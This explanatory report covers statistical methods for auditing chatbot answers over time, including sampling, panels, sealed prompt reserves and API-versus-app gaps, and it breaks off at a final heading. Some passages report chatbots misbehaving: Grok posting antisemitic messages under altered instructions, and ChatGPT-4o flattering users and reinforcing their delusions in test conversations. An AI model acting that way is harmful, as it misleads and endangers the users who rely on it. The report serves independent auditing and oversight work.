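# How to audit chatbots over time when their answers vary and their models change

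## Why a chatbot's answers vary and why its model may change unannounced

A chatbot audit is a systematic test of a chatbot's answers against a stated standard, such as factual accuracy. The auditor sends a set of questions, records and scores the answers, and calculates how often they fall short. Repeating the audit over months should show whether the chatbot is getting better or worse. That is hard to judge because the same question can get different answers a minute apart, and the company that runs the chatbot can change it at any time without telling anyone.

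Outside auditors are academic researchers, journalists, civil society groups and sometimes a single persistent user. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes their position as that of an unprivileged user, who can submit a question and collect the answer. The company keeps the model's internal parameters, the server logs and the release schedule to itself.

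Suppose an independent group checks four chatbots every week for false statements about voting procedures. (The group and its figures are invented throughout this report.) Its panel, the set of prompts it asks again on every audit date, has 200 questions. It asks each question twice. The second answer is a repeat, meaning another independent answer to the same prompt under the same conditions, so the group collects 400 answers per chatbot per week. It wants to know each chatbot's failure rate, which is the share of answers that break the audit's stated standard, for a specified population of prompts and way of using the chatbot. The true rate is near 10%.

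In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Metaxa and Engler (2026) cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

### How a model draws its words

The language model behind a chatbot writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the draw joins the text so far. Then the cycle starts again. With zᵢ for the score of token i and T for a setting known as temperature, the formula is

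pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service assistant with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
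|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

As the last column shows, a token that almost never appears at temperature 0.5 turns up about one time in thirteen at 2.0, although the model and its scores are the same. An audit at a low temperature can therefore understate how often users see rare errors at a higher one. Because each token becomes part of the context for the next, one unlikely token early on can also change the rest of the answer.

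### Why temperature zero does not settle it

At temperature zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. In practice, the answers often still vary, for a reason unrelated to random draws.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. Batch size depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens nearly tie for the top score, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model outputs, so other people's traffic can change a user's answer.

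Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates the effect. The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. The improved version was slower than the standard software, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate speed test.

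A fact-checker would accept both birthplaces, since Queens is part of New York City. Differently worded answers can therefore get the same verdict, but sometimes the verdict changes too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier findings that temperature-zero variation appears in the final answer that a program extracts, as well as in the raw text. Hardware adds more variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that successive requests to a commercial service are likely to run on different processors.

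*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured this baseline by running the same prompts 20 or 30 times each on two small models and dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini scored 0.24 and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.09, which is about seven and three distinct answers in 30 runs. A perfectly stable model would score 0.03, since its single answer would be divided by 30 runs. At temperature 0.7 both models scored 0.99, so nearly every run produced new wording. Nicholson ran the Llama model locally, one request at a time, so other people's traffic cannot fully explain its variation. The models are old, and the study counts changes in wording, which are a poor guide to how often an answer flips from right to wrong, the only change that matters for the voting group.

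Many auditors can't set the temperature to zero anyway. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, this Anthropic model ignores the temperature setting.

### Search, memory and hidden instructions

A chatbot's answers can also vary because the parts around its model vary. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the web changes by the hour. In July 2025, for example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained that when users asked its chatbot Grok 4 for its surname, the chatbot, which has none, searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

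When a chatbot remembers details about its users, two people who type the same question may be sending different inputs. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, and Metaxa and Engler list seven other companies and products that followed. The stored details can include a user's location, job and past conversations. In a voting audit, a remembered home state could rightly change the answer about a deadline.

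The developer also gives the model a system prompt, a set of default instructions that users usually can't see. Adding one sentence to it can change thousands of answers at once. Metaxa and Engler note that companies disclose such edits inconsistently. Companies may also put filters between the user and the model. Programs that reach a model through an application programming interface (API) may bypass some of these layers, which is one reason an API test can miss what people see in the app.

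### Chance, drift or a new deadline

Suppose one of the four chatbots gave the correct registration deadline for some state last week and gives a wrong one today. The difference may be due to chance. Perhaps the chatbot gets that deadline wrong three times in ten, and that rate hasn't changed since last week. Or the chatbot may have drifted. Drift is any lasting change in the distribution of a chatbot's answers, and drift that makes the chatbot worse on the audited standard is a regression. Or the state may have moved its deadline since last week, and the chatbot is still giving the old one.

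All three cases count as failures because the voter gets a wrong date, but they should be reported differently. For example, it is false to say that the chatbot got worse if the law changed and the chatbot's answers did not. Repeating the questions on the same day shows how much the answers vary by chance. A dated answer key, which the group checks against official sources before each audit, catches changes in the law. A shift in the results that neither chance nor a change in the law explains, and that persists over several audit dates, is good evidence of drift.

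Even then, the cause is uncertain, because a new page near the top of the search results can shift a chatbot's answers for months even if its maker has changed nothing.

### Changes that nobody announced

Grok answers questions in public on the social network X, and three times in 2025 it did so with altered instructions. The first time, in February, it briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved edit to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The second time, in May, Grok kept talking about "white genocide". According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, an "unauthorized modification" made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 directed Grok to give a specific response on a political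 topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

According to the company, the July case was an accident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes a thread in which the Grok team said an update to upstream code went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7. The update brought in obsolete instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and Grok posted antisemitic messages. KEYT reported that the update was active for 16 hours. An auditor who sampled Grok once a week, at an hour unrelated to the incident, would have had about a one in ten chance of sampling it while the update was active.

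Anthropic had problems the same summer that were much harder to see. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the servers that run its Claude models. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the error more frequent, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the software discard the most probable token.

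Users complained in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback and admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". The voting group would have done no better, because a 0.8% routing error affects only about three of its 400 weekly answers. Even if all three failed, failures would rise from 40 to at most 43. At 16%, a level that lasted only an hour, the failure rate would rise from 10% to 11.6% if misrouted answers failed twice as often as others. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. Two repeats in one session would therefore not be independent, since they would tend to both hit the bug or both miss it.

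In spring 2026 it happened again, this time in a product built on top of the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, to three changes. The first was a lower default for how long the model reasons, which the company had told users about. The second was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The third was a system-prompt instruction that capped the length of replies and lowered the score on one of the company's broader evaluations by 3%. None of this affected the API, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. But InfoQ (2026) reported that an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, had analyzed 6,852 of the tool's session files and found that it had moved from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ also noted that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her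 claims.

These are only the cases that became public, but a study by Chauvin and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often models change in general. They queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a named model to programs) every hour for more than four months. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at another, Chutes. Their test can't distinguish a new model from new server software, so the figures include any change in behavior, even harmless ones.

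### What a measured 10% means

Suppose the voting group finds 40 failures among one chatbot's 400 answers to 200 questions. The measured failure rate is 10%, but another 200 questions of the same kind, or the same questions an hour later, would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance error, would be 1.5 percentage points if all 400 answers were independent. They are not, because a chatbot that fails a question once tends to fail it again. The group's intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between questions, is 0.6, which raises the standard error to about 1.9 points (the formula is given with the choice of sample size).

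A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 6.3% to 13.7%. If the group repeated the exercise many times, drawing new prompts each time, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

Now suppose a vendor states that its chatbot fails 10% of the time, and the group decides to dispute this figure whenever its own measurement differs from it by more than 3.7 percentage points. Even if the vendor is right, the group will dispute the figure in about one audit in twenty. Such a dispute is a false alarm, which is a signal of change or failure when nothing has changed or failed. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size or, in this case, a gap between the stated and true failure rates. The group's power is about 71% if the true rate is 15%, but only about 20% if it is 12%.

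### The case for watching continuously

Metaxa and Engler argue that one-off audits are no longer enough and that researchers should build systems that question chatbots daily or weekly for years. Their four reasons, abbreviated DEEP, are that language models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded in larger software, and personalized. Ephemerality is the hardest to get around because nobody can go back and find out what a chatbot would have told voters last October. A researcher who later wants to know whether chatbot answers affected turnout will need answers that somebody collected at the time.

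Part of their evidence comes from their own project, AI Watchman, which asks chatbots questions on hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025 its data suggested that GPT-4.1 had begun to refuse more questions related to Israel. A month later GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while Texas debated a bill on abortion medication, and a week after that the rate was back to normal. The article cautions that such data cannot prove a cause. The increases could also be noise. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 200 topics with no real change would produce about ten false jumps every week, and chance tends to produce jumps that vanish after a week. The article gives no error bounds for either episode. The argument for keeping a record still holds, but a continuous audit needs stricter statistics than a single one.

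It also costs money. Metaxa and Engler report from preliminary work that a prompt needs fifteen to twenty-five repeats for a reliable result, across many models, topics and languages. The voting group collects only two answers per prompt because it wants the average over 200 prompts and can tolerate a poor estimate for any single one. Two answers would be far too few to show that a chatbot usually gets one particular state's deadline wrong.

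## Choosing the prompts

The voting group can ask 200 questions a week, while voters may ask chatbots many thousands. Whether the 200 represent what voters ask depends on how the group picks them, and the group can't pick them sensibly until it has decided what to measure.

### Writing down the target

The target quantity is the exact number an audit tries to estimate. Its definition states which prompts, users, product settings and dates it covers. "Chatbot A's failure rate" is too vague. The group could instead write: "the share of first answers containing a false statement about voting procedures when someone without an account asks the free web version of chatbot A a question in English about registration, identification or polling places, during the week of October 5, 2026, with each topic weighted by how often voters ask about it."

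The failure rate for first answers is different from the share of conversations that contain a failure. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of how auditors measure which sources and brands chatbots mention, separates the rate per first answer from the rate per turn and from the chance of at least one occurrence in a whole conversation. If 10% of answers failed independently, 41% of five-answer conversations would contain a failure.

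The definition of what an audit measures should also include what counts as a failure. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a disinformation research group, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on questions about voting in ten US states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). Of the answers to ordinary English questions, 12% were outdated or wrong, and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. The failure rate is therefore 12%, or 29% if incomplete answers count (the parts are rounded). *Introducing NewsBench*, which covers voting and other news topics such as Iran and the economy, reports a factual error in about 30% of answers. These figures don't contradict each other, because each measures something different.

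The group must also decide whether its number describes only the 200 questions or all questions like them. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were chosen. The voting group's standard error is 1.9 points for all such questions and about 0.9 points for its own 200 alone. Two chatbots can therefore differ clearly on the 200 questions even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

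### Where prompts come from

A sampling frame is the list from which an auditor draws prompts. No outsider has a complete list of what voters ask chatbots, so every frame is a substitute with its own bias.

Logs of real conversations show what people type, including misspellings. Researchers have released two large collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but Martinez cautions that real prompts are not necessarily representative. Both collections come from people who chose to use a particular chat service, and those people are probably more technical than the average voter. The chatbot companies have much better logs, but outsiders rarely see them.

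Search data partly solves this problem. The British consumer group Which? used search trends to choose 15 personal finance questions for a test of five AI tools. Search data is a better guide to topics than to wording, since someone who types "voter id ohio" into a search engine may describe their whole situation to a chatbot.

Researchers can survey voters about what they have asked chatbots. This can reach people missing from the public logs, but respondents forget what they asked and tidy up their wording. Surveys are also expensive. If one respondent in twenty had asked a chatbot about voting, a survey of 1,000 people would yield questions from only 50.

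Experts produce questions that are easier to score. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* used six questions drawn at random from 79 with verifiable answers, which the researchers had gathered from fact-checkers, news organizations and official guides. Such lists lean towards what experts worry about and what official guides already answer. The choice of places can lean the same way. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted election officials about their prompts, but they picked their ten states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were being contested in court, and they warn against reading the results as a national estimate.

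A language model can write thousands of prompts. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) presents 22,000 question-and-answer pairs generated from gov.uk, the British government's website. A question based on an official page tends to have a clear official answer, so a set like this may miss the muddled situations in which a chatbot is most likely to go wrong. Martinez adds that prompts generated from expert descriptions may already use the terms that users are trying to discover. Generated prompts also don't show how often people ask each question.

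Collecting more answers doesn't correct any of these biases. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report on 151,872 answers across 63 battleground races, but those answers provide very little evidence about a quiet county election. Weighting can't make up for questions missing from the frame either. If the frame has no Spanish questions, reweighting the English ones won't show how a chatbot answers in Spanish. That omission can hide a large difference. Across the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish.

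The voting group would do best to combine sources. It could take topics and their frequencies from search data and a survey, wording from logs, and correct answers from election officials.

### Three strata and their weights

If the group drew 200 questions at random from its frame, it might by bad luck get only 30 about polling places. Stratified sampling prevents this. The auditor divides the frame into strata (groups of prompts that don't overlap), draws a set number from each, and combines the results with weights. With wₕ for the weight of stratum h and pₕ for its failure rate, the combined estimate is

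p = Σₕ wₕ pₕ

Here are invented figures for the voting group, weighted by use:

| Stratum | Share of voters' questions | Failure rate | Contribution to the total | Prompts in proportion to use | Prompts under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 50% | 6% | 3 points | 100 | 82 |
| Identification | 30% | 10% | 3 points | 60 | 62 |
| Polling places | 20% | 20% | 4 points | 40 | 56 |
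| All | 100% | | 10% | 200 | 200 |

The last column follows a rule that *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934. It gives more prompts to strata that are large or that vary a lot:

nₕ = n · wₕSₕ / Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ

Sₕ is the standard deviation within the stratum, which for a yes-or-no outcome is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). The three standard deviations are 0.24, 0.30 and 0.40. Multiplied by the weights, they give 0.119, 0.090 and 0.080. Registration makes up 41% of the sum, so it gets 82 prompts. Asking each question twice shrinks every Sₕ by the same factor if the intraclass correlation is the same in each stratum, so the factor cancels.

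The gain is small. The standard error of the combined estimate is 1.90 points without strata, 1.87 with proportional allocation and 1.83 with Neyman allocation. The gain was somewhat larger on a real benchmark in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), where proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to about 91% of that of plain random sampling, and an approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to about 84%. A bad guess at the variances can also do harm. In one case in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), human verdicts did not vary at all in five of the strata, so extra labels there would have been wasted.

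The voting group's four chatbots share one panel, and an allocation that suits one may not suit the others. Giving polling places modestly more prompts is still worthwhile, mainly because it makes the estimate of that stratum's failure rate more precise. With 56 prompts instead of 40, the standard error falls from 5.7 percentage points to 4.8.

However the group divides the prompts among the strata, it must apply the strata's weights when it calculates the overall score. If it used the 82, 62 and 56 prompts and averaged all the answers equally, it would get 11.2% instead of 10%, only because it had asked more of the hard questions. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a text-labeling study, warns that a score pooled over an arbitrary mix of strata "estimates no well-defined quantity".

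Weights can also reflect harm. Suppose the group judges that a wrong answer about registration is three times as harmful as one about polling places, because a missed deadline can keep someone from voting, while a wrong address may only mean a second trip. It judges a wrong answer about identification to be twice as harmful as one about polling places. Multiplying these scores by the shares of use gives weights of 65% for registration, 26% for identification and 9% for polling places, and the failure rate drops to 8.3%. Both figures are correct, but the group has to say that 8.3% no longer describes how often the chatbot fails on a typical question.

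Martinez shows that an overall rate can depend heavily on the weight given to each kind of question. In one published study, Google showed an AI-written answer for 17.4% of a set of shopping queries, 51.5% of a set of general queries and 94.6% of a set of explanatory questions. Combining these rates with two different sets of weights gives an overall rate of 39.7% or 70.5%. Weights can also reverse the ranking of two systems, but only if each is better at a different kind of question. The group should therefore fix its weights before it sees any results and publish the rate for each kind of question, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

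### Paraphrases are not new questions

The group could turn 40 questions into 200 prompts by wording each one five ways, but the five wordings of each question would form one cluster. A chatbot that has the wrong deadline for Ohio will probably give it however the voter phrases the question. If the correlation between wordings of the same question is 0.5, the 200 prompts provide as much information about the failure rate as 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67, separate questions.

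Paraphrases can also distort the weights. In a plain average over all prompts, a question with ten wordings counts ten times as much as a question with one. Martinez solves this by averaging over the wordings of each question first and then over the questions.

A true paraphrase leaves the correct answer unchanged. "When do I have to register in Ohio?" and "What is Ohio's registration deadline?" are the same question, but "I moved to Ohio last week, can I still vote?" is a different one. Auditors can use true paraphrases to test whether a chatbot's accuracy depends on wording. Some of the apparent dependence can come from the scoring, for example when a program misses a correct answer in an unexpected format.

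### Fixed, fresh and rotating panels

To measure change, the group should ask the same questions each time. Some questions are harder than others, so if the questions are new each week, a harder batch can make the chatbot seem worse when it hasn't changed. With a fixed panel of questions, these differences in difficulty cancel when the group subtracts last week's rate from this week's. A rotating panel, which replaces some of the questions on each date, is a compromise.

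This table gives the standard error of the measured change between two dates for the voting group, assuming that each question's own failure rate has stayed the same:

| Panel of 200 | Between consecutive weeks | Between dates ten weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Rotating, 20 questions replaced each week | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Fixed core of 100, plus 100 of which 20 are replaced each week | 1.5 points | 1.9 points (core only) |
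| Fresh each week | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |

Fresh questions each week are better for measuring the level. If the chatbot stays the same and the group averages ten weeks of results, the standard error falls to 0.6 points with fresh questions but stays near 1.7 with a fixed panel, because the sampling error from the original choice of questions repeats every week.

A fixed panel also ages. Deadlines pass, correct answers change, and voters move on to other questions. Suppose that by election week only 10% of questions are about registration, 30% are about identification and 60% are about polling places. With the failure rates in each stratum unchanged, the rate that voters face has risen from 10% to 15.6%. To keep this apart from drift, Martinez splits a change in two:

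change = Σ old weight × (new rate − old rate) + Σ (new weight − old weight) × new rate

Here the change in the chatbot's answers (the first sum) is zero, and the change in what people ask (the second sum) is 5.6 points. The group should publish both, since voters care about the total and a claim that the chatbot has regressed depends on the first sum.

For a weekly audit that runs for months, keeping a core set of prompts fixed and rotating the rest seems the best choice. This design loses little precision from week to week, keeps comparisons over longer gaps usable, and leaves room for new topics.

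### Leaks and the sealed reserve

Vendors can also learn the prompts in a fixed panel, since every prompt passes through their servers. If the group also publishes its questions and answers, they may end up in training data, or a chatbot with web search may find them. The chatbot would then do better on the panel without giving voters better answers.

A sealed reserve is a set of prompts that the auditor keeps secret and sends to no chatbot until it wants to check for this. To build one, the auditor draws 400 questions instead of 200 and splits each stratum in half at random, keeping all wordings of a question in the same half. One half becomes the public panel and the other becomes the reserve. The auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the reserve file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. This lets the auditor prove later that it did not pick the questions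 after the fact.

Some months later, the auditor asks the questions in both halves on the same day. Because questions were assigned to the halves at random, the two failure rates should be about equal unless the public half has leaked. Suppose the chatbot now fails 5% of the public questions and still fails 10% of the reserve questions. The gap is 5 points with a standard error of 2.3, which is slightly more than chance would usually produce. With 100 reserve questions instead of 200, the standard error would be 3.0, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a leak.

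If both rates had fallen to 5%, voters would be getting better answers, whatever the vendor's reasons. A gap between the rates doesn't prove cheating, because a web search could have caused it. The reserve works only once with each vendor, because using it reveals it to the vendor. The group then needs a new one.

Sealed tests also exist on a larger scale. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a program to evaluate models on blind datasets.

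### The 2024 US election study

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used the largest fixed panel of prompts on an election. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They added 32 unrelated questions from standard benchmarks, for a total of 12,638 prompts. From July 23 to November 12, 2024, they ran the prompts on 12 models, querying most of the models daily and the rest weekly. This cost $33,482 on top of donated credits.

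The design helps separate the causes of a change in answers. The answers to 158 of the questions, such as the date of the election, should not depend on campaign news, while the answers to the other 415 might. Eight models could not get news from the web, so if their answers shifted, something in the system had changed.

Cen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tracked how far it lay from that model's average answer to the same question. They saw lasting jumps on September 3, September 24 and October 2. The October jump appeared only in GPT-4o and matched a known update. The September jumps have no clear explanation. Several Claude and GPT models shared the September 3 jump, and because these models come from rival companies, the cause could also lie in the researchers' own software. Another jump, in a search-equipped version of GPT-4o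 in mid-October, may have come from the study's limit of 128 tokens per answer, since more answers broke off early around that time.

The study is good evidence that models' answers to these questions changed during the campaign, though often the change was only a slight rewording. It does not show how often voters would get wrong answers, because the distances measure change, not accuracy. Only 16 of the 573 questions were about the election process, while 274 asked for predictions of results or exit polls, which few voters are likely to ask for in that form. The researchers also used APIs instead of the chatbot apps, partly because the apps limited the number of questions and personalized their answers.

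### Full Fact's 22 questions

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

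Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

Asking the same 22 questions every day is a good way to measure how much their answers vary, but it reveals much less about other questions. At one answer per question per day, each chatbot gave 1,540 answers. Suppose the 22 questions were a random sample, and the voting group's invented 10% failure rate and intraclass correlation of 0.6 applied. The standard error for the wider population of questions would still be about 5 percentage points, and more days would barely reduce it. Full Fact has also published its questions and model answers, which lets anyone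 check its work but exposes the panel to leaks if Full Fact reuses the questions.

A separate trial shows how much the choice of questions matters. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models replied with misinformation. Auditors therefore can't extend the benchmark's reassuring result on civic questions to new hoaxes.

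## Testing the product that people use

The voting group now has 200 questions and must decide where to send them. Voters use a website or a phone app. A program can send the same questions through an API, but this may bypass the chat product's system prompt, filters, search and memory.

### The cheap route and the realistic one

An auditor using an API can pick a model by name, switch search on or off and collect thousands of answers overnight. Cen and colleagues used APIs to study the 2024 election, and Fortune (2025) reported that they gathered more than 16 million responses. Chat products are far slower to test. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, automated the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites and limited themselves to 150 questions in any three-hour period. At that pace, 16 million answers would take about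 36 years, but the voting group could collect its 400 answers per chatbot in about eight hours.

Researchers tested websites from the outside long before they tested chatbots. *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, sets out the method as a way to detect discrimination by internet platforms. The auditor creates test accounts that differ in one respect, gives them all the same task and compares what the platform returns. If nothing else differs, that one difference explains any gap in the results beyond chance. In a chatbot audit, the difference can be the route used to reach the chatbot, such as the public app or the API.

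### Seven systems, nine benchmarks, two routes

Wang and three colleagues at Stanford compared the routes for two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They took their questions from nine benchmarks, which are standard question sets with a fixed scoring rule. The questions covered science, arithmetic, common sense, factual knowledge, social bias and the tendency to side with whoever is asking. Between March 6 and May 24, 2026, they ran every question five times through each route and collected about 102,000 answers.

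The researchers spent most of their effort keeping everything else equal. They opened new accounts, used one subscription tier per company, turned memory off and sent all requests from the same network. Each trial started in a fresh Chrome profile with no cookies or history. For each question, the software prepared every session before submitting the question to all of them within seconds, so that a model update was unlikely to happen between the submissions by the two routes. The researchers turned off search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so they asked it, by both routes, not to search.

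The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the chat product's answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the chat product, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Chat answers were also less consistent. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chat product.

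Individual results varied much more than the averages suggest:

| System | Test | API score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not siding with whoever asks | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | Working out what a blank refers to | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | Expert factual questions | 63.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | School science | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | Completing everyday scenarios | 88.3% | 91.3% |

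For the voting group, an error of 3.4 points would be almost twice the standard error of 1.9, and asking more questions wouldn't reduce that 3.4-point error.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat product. First they added system prompts that people had circulated publicly as those of the chat products. This lowered test-retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat products' 94.8%, but it didn't meaningfully narrow the gap in accuracy. The researchers report that the average size of that gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging the 45 separate gaps they list gives 3.8 points before and 4.2 after. With the added prompts, GPT 5.3 Instant's score on everyday scenarios fell to 63%, compared with 91% for the chat product. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

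Changing the sampling settings, including temperature, did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight trials, while changing how long the model reasoned significantly affected it in one of eight.

One weakness of the study is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the API and the chat product ran the same model, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. The paper is also inconsistent about whether every question got a new chat. According to the main text, each one did, but according to an appendix, the social-bias questions ran one after another in a single session. This is a minor worry, because rerunning those questions in fresh chats gave nearly the same scores for the two systems tested. It matters more for the voting group that the researchers turned search off, because voters will usually have it on, and search could widen or reverse the gap.

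### Conversations that feed delusions

Longer conversations can differ even more. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 respond to a user who is drifting into conspiracy theories or mania. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and route. Research assistants pasted the messages into the ChatGPT website by hand, and two people graded every reply. They marked harmful behaviors, such as flattery and delusion reinforcement, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

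| Average score per turn | Harmful, API | Harmful, chat | Helpful, API | Helpful, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

Testing ChatGPT-4o through the API made the product look far worse than it was. The chat version's score for referring the user to outside help was 40 times as high. For ChatGPT-5, the API version scored better than the chat version, but the gaps in harmful behavior (0.3, standard error about 0.8) and helpful behavior (1.8, standard error about 1.0) are small enough to be chance. The ChatGPT-4o gap in harmful behavior (5.3, standard error about 2.0) is much harder to attribute to chance.

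OpenAI offered both of these API models as a way to test what ChatGPT users get, so an auditor who chose them would have been following the company's own advice.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with those of SpiralBench, a benchmark whose creator had run the same 14 opening prompts in mid-August. An AI grader scored both runs. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times. ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviors outweighed its helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but the helpful ones dominated in October. A difference in how the two teams ran the test is unlikely to explain this change, because ChatGPT-4o's scores held steady.

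The API name was the same on both dates, gpt-5-chat-latest. According to OpenAI's documentation, that name points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the model can change while the name stays the same. Other API names, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, contain a date and are meant to stay with one version. Auditors should use the undated name to follow the product, or a dated name to keep testing the same version. In both cases they should record the name and the date of the test.

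### Can an auditor correct for the gap?

The group can't measure the gap once and subtract it from every later API result, because the gap depends too much on the system and the question. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models on psychological questionnaires and found that the API versions scored lower on hostility, although the researchers had expected the chat products to have the stricter safeguards. The gap can also change overnight if a company edits the chat product's system prompt and leaves the API alone.

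A better method is to measure the gap again on each audit date. The group would send 1,000 questions through the API, also send 200 of them to the chat product, and add the average difference on those 200 to the API failure rate. But this adds little precision. Suppose the group collects one answer per question by each route, and two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, whichever route they come from. The standard error would be 1.94 points, compared with 2.12 if the group used only the chat product's answers to the 200 questions.

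The API is still useful for finding causes. If failures jump in the chat product but not in the API, the group should first suspect the layers around the model. If it sent the whole panel by both routes for one week, with two answers each, the gap in failure rates would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. A true gap of 3.4 points would show up as significant about 72% of the time.

### The dispute over the October voting test

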